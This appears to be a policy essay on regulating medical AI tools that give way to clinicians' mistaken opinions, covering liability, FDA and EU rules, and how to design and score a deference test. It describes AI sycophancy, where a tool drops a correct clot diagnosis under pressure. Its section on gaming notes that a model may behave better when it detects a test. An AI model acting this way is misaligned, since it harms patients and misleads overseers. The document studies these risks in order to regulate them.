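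Opinion about who is responsible seems to depend on who might have to pay. Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. In a survey of European radiologists described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

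The case for making the maker pay is that it can correct the fault for every customer at once, measure the result, and spread the cost through its prices. Gringras argues that a company whose model identifies a life-threatening condition and then suppresses it is harder to defend than one whose model gives bad advice. The objection is that a maker liable for every endorsed mistake would protect itself in ways that burden doctors, perhaps by having the tool list a clot as a possible diagnosis for every sore leg and never remove it. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), which concerns AI that acts as the doctor, describes a related danger called "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape both the advice and the record that courts will later use. A maker could, for example, keep only the tool's final answer in the log. Limiting the maker's liability to harm caused by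 a proven defect would reduce defensive warnings, and a duty to preserve logs would reduce manipulation of the record.

Making the hospital pay has practical appeal because hospitals choose the tool, employ many of the doctors, hold the logs and can usually afford it. A hospital that bears the whole loss will also demand better tools, which may influence a maker more than occasional lawsuits. But a hospital can't retrain a model, and a small practice can't test one or negotiate. Proposals for strict enterprise liability would go further by making organisations in the supply chain pay without proof of fault. Sie objects in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that these proposals stretch tort law beyond its principles by treating it as a tool of regulation.

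Sharing the loss fits the facts of the calf-pain case best, because the doctor made the mistake and the tool didn't maintain the correction. Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, model a problem in which both the producer and the user must take care, and compare strict liability, negligence and mixtures of the two. However, someone has to set each party's share of the loss, and experts may argue over the shares for years. Nguyen and colleagues would add joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that the patient doesn't bear the risk that one of them is insolvent, though they concede that this could burden smaller developers.

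A no-fault scheme would pay the patient without deciding who was careless. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment, including some failures to diagnose, and in return bars most lawsuits for the same losses. Under such a scheme, the calf-pain patient would not have to argue about whether the tool was defective or what the doctor would have done after a different reply. She would still have to show that a timely diagnosis would have prevented the injury, which is much easier. However, no court would order the maker to disclose its tests, and the maker would have less reason to run them. A levy on makers that rose with their tools' deference rates could restore some of that incentive, but only if someone measured those rates in a way that makers couldn't manipulate.

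## Whether regulators could require a test for deference

The FDA could require a deference test today for any tool that is legally a device. It has no such power over exempt software, which may include many of the tools doctors now consult. Other authorities can regulate some of that software, mostly by policing what makers claim about it.

### What the FDA can ask for

Before selling a device, a maker usually has to show the FDA what could go wrong and what it has done about it. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on generative AI in mental health, records an agency official stressing ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. Under that standard, a maker lists foreseeable hazards, reduces them, and checks that the reduction worked. For a diagnostic tool, a doctor stating a wrong diagnosis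 is a foreseeable hazard. An FDA reviewer could ask why it isn't on the maker's list, request test results, and put the application on hold until they arrive.

Congress has told the agency to ask for no more than it needs. This "least burdensome" principle probably wouldn't prevent it from requiring a deference test, because a computer can run most of the test.

Special controls, the requirements that the FDA attaches to a whole type of moderate-risk device, would have a wider effect. According to the same minutes, the controls for existing digital therapies that don't use AI include software validation, hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. If the calf-pain tool reached the market through De Novo classification, the route for new kinds of device, the FDA could include a deference test in the controls for its type. Every later maker that claimed its tool was equivalent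 would have to meet those controls.

That assumes the tool has no cleared predecessor, and sources seem to disagree about whether one exists. After August 2026, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Yet in June the company UpDoc had announced that the agency had cleared its diabetes app, which uses language models to talk to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) confirms that the agency cleared the app on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator.

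Both statements can be true. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA has described generative-AI devices as those in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and it evidently doesn't count UpDoc as one. That classification is debatable, since talking is a large part of what the app does. But the FDA has apparently not cleared any device in which a language model makes the medical judgment, so the calf-pain tool would still be new.

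UpDoc's design also prevents one kind of deference. A patient who insists on a different dose can presumably change the conversation but not the calculated dose, because the patient's opinion isn't an input. Diagnosis is much harder to reduce to a fixed algorithm, which is why makers use language models for it.

The FDA can also ask for human-factors (usability) studies to see whether doctors notice that their own opinion changed the tool's answer. FDA guidance suggests at least 15 participants from each group of users. Fifteen is enough to find a confusing screen but too few to measure how often doctors are misled. If the tool's agreement would mislead one doctor in ten, there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that none of the 15 would be misled.

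After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that come to its attention. But people would rarely notice deference. The doctor in the calf-pain case would probably remember a missed diagnosis, not a software fault. The FDA can also order a maker to study a device already on the market if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The agency could use such an order to make the maker search its logs for recommendations that the tool dropped after a user's message containing no new finding. This would work much better than waiting for complaints.

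None of this applies to non-device CDS. For a tool under enforcement discretion, however, the FDA could require the maker to have tested for deference, which it doesn't seem to have done so far. Its discretion already comes with conditions, such as that only one recommendation be clinically appropriate. Guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignored the new condition would be selling an unauthorised device without the FDA's promise not to take enforcement action.

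### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative-AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a grid for rating risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to act to acting by itself. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher a function scores, the more evidence its maker would need.

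The calf-pain tool would score high on consequences, since a missed clot can kill. Its place on the other axis is less clear. Its first reply directed action by suggesting a scan, but its second recommended nothing. A reviewer who rated only the second reply would consider the tool less risky, although it had become more dangerous. The FDA seems alert to this problem, since it would judge conversations by how they realistically develop and would count sending too few people for urgent care as a failure, as well as sending too many. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency asks whether a function is riskier when generalists use it instead of specialists. Generalists are presumably less likely to notice when an answer that agrees with them is wrong.

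For review before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the device through large sets of test cases, which the agency calls benchmarking. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from, and six of them come close to deference:

| Element | What the FDA would probe | How deference could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Over-reassurance, too little or too much escalation | The scan disappears |
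| Staying within scope | Emotional manipulation, drift in long conversations | The tool gives way after repeated pressure |
| Calibration | False confidence | A bare opinion makes the tool nearly certain |
| Gathering and analysing information | Incomplete lists of diagnoses, premature closure | The list shrinks to the doctor's diagnosis |
| Communication | Automation bias, among other things | The doctor takes an echo for confirmation |
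| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations | The answer changes although the facts don't |

The other four are medical knowledge, calculations such as dosing, performance across patient groups, and the behavior of systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Whether this would catch a deferring tool depends on the test cases. A maker could examine all ten elements using neutral prompts, and the calf-pain tool might pass every one, because it finds the clot when nobody objects. Robustness to rewording is the closest match, but "surely a strain" adds an opinion to the findings rather than rewording them, and the tester has to decide in advance that the opinion shouldn't matter. The simplest way to fit deference into the FDA's scheme would be to require that some cases for each relevant element include a clinician who is wrong.

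Clinical confirmation would follow benchmarking, and the paper offers five methods for it. In shadow deployment, one of the cheaper methods, the device runs alongside real care but staff never see its output. This can't show how a tool responds to objections, because no doctor sees an answer to object to. Another method, which uses trained actors as patients, is much better suited to testing for deference.

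### Monitoring instead of testing

The FDA also asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if makers monitored their devices more closely after sale. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for changes in performance. Innolitics thinks this is the most important idea in the paper, arguing that a study before sale examines one fixed version of a product and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward.

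The trade looks worse for deference than for most faults. Few users complain when software agrees with them, though they do complain when it wrongly contradicts them. A clinician who reviews a sample of final answers would see that the doctor and the tool agreed that a patient had a strain, which looks reassuring. To detect deference, the reviewer would have to read the whole conversation and know how the patient fared. Repeating a deference benchmark would work, but the maker might as well run it before the first sale too.

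Formal policy on deference testing may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case. It approved the first plans for pre-agreed software changes as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. A reviewer could likewise ask for a deference test before the FDA issues guidance.

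### What the FDA has heard

The agency already knows about sycophancy. At the November 2025 committee meeting, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker named it as one of two major weaknesses of language models, along with their poor ability to detect gaps in their knowledge. Andrew Trister, chief medical officer of the health-technology company Verily, also mentioned sycophantic design as a risk, but in consumer products. He contrasted these with clinical settings, where a clinician can supervise, although in the calf-pain case the supervising clinician was the source of the error.

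In its recorded answers to the FDA's questions, the committee listed risks including missed signs of harm, invented advice, performance drift, bias and privacy, but didn't mention sycophancy. But one member, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

A month later, six scholars from Stanford and two other universities were more direct. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for chatbot design that prevents sycophancy, a trusted outside evaluator, and technical access so that others can test the models people actually use. It was about therapy chatbots, but outside access would be just as useful for a diagnostic tool. Three of the six were also among the sixteen Stanford scholars who filed a response to the August paper on 19 October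 2026, the last day for comments.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other providers want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That seems right for deference, since a maker can run thousands of staged disagreements before launch, while a doctor sees one conversation at a time.

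In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, says it would rather test devices on specific tasks than certify their general "competency". It also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. These proposals are quite compatible with a test for deference. One of the tasks the Chamber suggests is "responding appropriately as new information emerges", and a tool can't do that well if it responds the same way when there is no new information.

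The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design around them. Companies already do this at the boundary between devices and exempt software. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says that most generative-AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A demanding deference test that applied only to devices would give makers another reason to design tools that don't count as devices.

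### Other federal, state and European rules

Federal certification of health-record software covers some tools that the FDA can't regulate. Certification is voluntary, but most hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. A 2024 rule required developers of certified software to disclose how the predictive tools they supply were built and tested, and to manage risks that include validity, reliability and safety. The disclosure is often called a model card. The rule relied mainly on disclosure and set no pass mark. It covered only tools that the record developer supplied, so it didn't apply to a separate app that a doctor opened. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the model-card requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. The department could add deference rates to the required disclosures, but its proposal would reduce what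 developers must disclose.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims by most companies, whether or not their products are devices. If a maker advertises an "independent second opinion" when its own tests show that the tool usually sides with the doctor, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. Its settlements over health claims often require a company to have sound scientific evidence before repeating similar claims, which in this case would mean a deference test. The FTC would find it harder to act against a maker that promised nothing about independence.

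The FTC may also affect what states can do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered it to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and the Commission published a proposed statement in July 2026. That reasoning could support a state law requiring tools to keep correct diagnoses when users push back, since the law would protect truthful outputs and a tool that replaces an accurate answer with an agreeable one might itself be deceptive. But a maker could object that a law forcing its tool to add warnings and counterarguments dictates what the tool says. Courts would decide, since an agency can't displace state law just by publishing its opinion.

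States have more room to regulate exempt software than devices, because the federal clause that blocks extra state requirements applies only to devices. They have often required disclosure. California, for instance, makes clinics label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A state could go further and require hospitals, which it licenses, to buy only tools with published deference rates.

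Regulators could also use consumer-protection law. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures it advertised in future. Regulators could demand the same of a maker that advertised a low deference rate.

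In the European Union, the AI Act comes closest to requiring the test, though its rules for medical devices don't apply until August 2028. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks and test the systems against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, a statement of that accuracy in the instructions, and as much resilience as possible to errors that arise when people interact with the system, such as a doctor's mistaken remark. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias.

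None of these articles mentions deference or sets a threshold. Technical standards will probably supply much of the detail, and a maker that follows the official ones will be presumed to comply. If those standards define robustness only as resistance to typing errors and missing data, a European tool could comply and still drop the clot diagnosis when its user disagrees.

### A fair test

A deference test should examine the finished product. The FDA has adopted this principle in its paper, which says to evaluate the device as deployed, "not the foundation model standing alone".

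The tester would run each case in the four versions used earlier to compare imaginary tools: the findings alone, and the findings plus a wrong opinion, a right opinion or a decisive new fact. The cases should include many dangerous conditions that resemble minor ones, because deference does the most harm in those cases.

The test script should include the kinds of pressure doctors usually apply: saying "surely a strain", mentioning the working diagnosis in the first message, and asking for a discharge note that takes it for granted. Doctors rarely announce that they are Chief of Medicine or invent a journal article. The script should also continue for several turns, because a tool with a 1% chance of giving way at each message has about a 4% chance of doing so by the fourth.

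The test must also give a tool credit for accepting a correction backed by a finding or an argument. Otherwise, a maker could pass by building a rigid tool. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected most challenges, both right and wrong, so it would do well on one half of this test and badly on the other. If a doctor asserts the right diagnosis without supporting it, the tool should consider the diagnosis and say what would settle the matter, rather than switch its answer.

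Some of the test cases should be secret. The FDA's paper notes that public test sets can leak into a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients. An outside body could write new cases from recent records, keep them private and retire them after use. It should also vary the wording, so that a maker can't pass the test by training its tool to resist particular words, such as "surely".

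Finally, the test should have real clinicians use the tool. Digital Health Insights raises the question of whether to grade a device by itself or together with its user. This matters for deference because a tool that gives way but tells the doctor why may do little harm. Researchers could hire actors to play patients and give each doctor a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis. Randomly assigning the doctors to the ordinary tool or to a version that keeps its answer would also provide the evidence on causation that the calf-pain patient lacks.

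Running the test would cost much less than writing the cases. At an invented price of ten cents per conversation, running 300 cases in four versions, ten times each, would take 12,000 conversations and cost $1,200. If a physician needs an hour to write and check each case, at an invented rate of $150, the cases would cost $45,000. The study with doctors would cost far more than either, so a regulator might require it only for tools that handle dangerous conditions.

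### How many cases are enough

Suppose a tester takes 300 cases that a tool gets right under a neutral prompt, adds a wrong opinion to each, and finds that the tool keeps every answer. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the tool's true deference rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A tool that deferred 1% of the time would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of keeping all 300 answers, and one that deferred more often would have a smaller chance.

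When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. By that rule, Pieces Technologies would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support its claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000.

If the tool failed three of 300 cases, the tester could say only that its true failure rate is below about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 1% despite three failures, the tester would need about 775 cases.

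A regulator that required a perfect score would also fail many good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 300 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a tool with a rate of 0.1% would fail the test about one time in four. If the tester used 1,000 cases and allowed up to four failures, the regulator would have at least as much protection against tools with rates above 1%, and a tool with a rate of 0.1% would almost always pass.

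These calculations assume 300 different patients. A tester who ran the calf-pain case 300 times would learn a lot about how the tool handles that conversation, but almost nothing about how it handles chest pain. The result also applies only to the kinds of patient and pressure included in the test.

Subtracting retest noise adds to the uncertainty. If a tool drops 5% of its correct answers on a neutral retest and 8% after a wrong opinion, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 4 points with 300 cases, so the opinion may have had no effect. With 3,000 cases, the margin shrinks to a little over 1 point. A regulator might reasonably decide to count every dropped diagnosis, whatever the cause, since the patient suffers the same harm, but it would then be testing reliability as well as deference.

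### Who sets the pass mark

Lenz thinks the FDA's proposed testing is much the same as the verification and validation that makers of device software already do, and that the hard part is the number of cases. Choosing the pass mark seems at least as hard, because nothing in medicine or statistics makes 1% the right figure. Few of the models in published medical experiments would meet it.

Regulators could compare the tool with people. For questions that have no single right answer, the FDA suggests using the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". For deference, the fair comparison would be with a colleague whom the doctor consults. Researchers could put doctors through the same script, have another doctor object, and count how many give up a correct diagnosis. If human consultants often gave way out of politeness or respect for rank, matching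 them would be a low standard. The tool ought to do better, because people would buy it partly to avoid those habits.

A single pass mark would also apply the same standard to a mild rash as to a possible blood clot. A better rule would set a strict limit on how often the tool agrees with a doctor's mistake in conditions where that mistake can kill and checking is easy, and a looser limit elsewhere. The tool would also have to meet a separate limit on needless challenges, or makers would pass the test by having it challenge doctors too often.

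The maker shouldn't choose these limits alone, since it would choose ones it can meet. Under the FDA's proposals, makers would fix their methods and criteria before testing, and the people who judge the answers would be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Independence matters here because a deferential judge might accept a doctor's diagnosis as correct merely because it appears in the transcript.

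Little is known about the products doctors use, so a regulator would do better to begin by requiring makers to report how often their tools defer to users, without setting a pass mark. Hospitals could then compare tools, and after a year or two the regulator would know what rates makers can achieve. In the meantime, however, a deferential tool could stay on sale, and buyers may not understand the fault its maker has disclosed.

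### Gaming and updates

Makers have several ways to score well without improving the product. A tool could avoid giving a firm diagnosis, so that it has none to abandon. The tester should therefore count a change from "probably a clot" to "several causes are possible" as a partial failure, and should also penalise vague answers to clear cases. A model may detect the style of a test and behave better than it does in a clinic, which is a reason to build cases from real conversations. A maker might also submit a slow, careful configuration and sell a faster one. Checking a sample of conversations from the product on sale would reveal the switch.

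Even an honestly reported score can go out of date. If the maker rents its model from another company, that company may replace it without the maker's consent, and the new version may be more accurate but also more deferential. In its paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and handle such changes. A contract can fix the version or require notice, and the maker can rerun the test before switching. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes in advance. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that UpDoc's clearance included one. A plan for the calf-pain tool could allow a new model only if its deference rate stayed below an agreed limit.

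However, frequent retesting uses up the secret cases. If a maker can submit twenty versions and sell whichever passes, one may pass by luck. With the 300-case test that allows no failures, a tool whose true failure rate is 1% has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts. The regulator should count all the attempts and use new cases for the final one.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary confidential file in which model developers would describe their models, list known failures in health care and promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. Deference rates would fit well in it, but only as a warning about what to test, since the device maker's design can raise or lower them. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

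### Whether the result would count in court

In most American states, a maker that passed a required test could show the jury the result, but the jury could still find the tool defective. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats compliance with a safety regulation as relevant but not conclusive, because regulations often set only a minimum. Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, courts presume that a maker isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question. The patient can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information from the agency.

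A highly specific federal test might protect makers even more. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that detailed FDA rules on tampon warnings displaced a claim that the warnings should have included more. A maker could argue similarly if the FDA wrote an exact deference limit into the special controls for that maker's type of device. At the November 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that companies may shield themselves behind the agency's authorisation, making it harder for injured people to obtain redress. If the FDA sets a limit, it should therefore choose one it would accept as the final standard.

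A passing score helps the maker in court only as far as the test resembles the facts of the case. If the test used a single objection and the doctor in the case had objected to the tool's advice three times, the patient's expert would point out the difference. The expert would also point out any changes the maker had made to the model since the test.

Failing a required test would hurt a maker more than passing it would help. Under the *Restatement*, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the regulation was meant to reduce. The patient would still have to prove causation, but she could skip most of the argument about risk and utility. The European Union's new product liability directive requires courts to presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the AI Act's rules apply,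 a patient who proved that a tool didn't meet the requirements of Article 15 might benefit from that presumption.

Even a voluntary test could affect lawsuits. If a respected body published a standard for deference, plaintiffs could cite it against makers that ignored it, as the experts in *Lowe v. Cerner* cited usability standards. Makers that met the standard could cite it in their defence, though Cerner's government certificate didn't prevent a trial.

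A mandatory test would also weaken the incentive that liability gives makers to avoid testing, because no maker could gain by choosing not to test.
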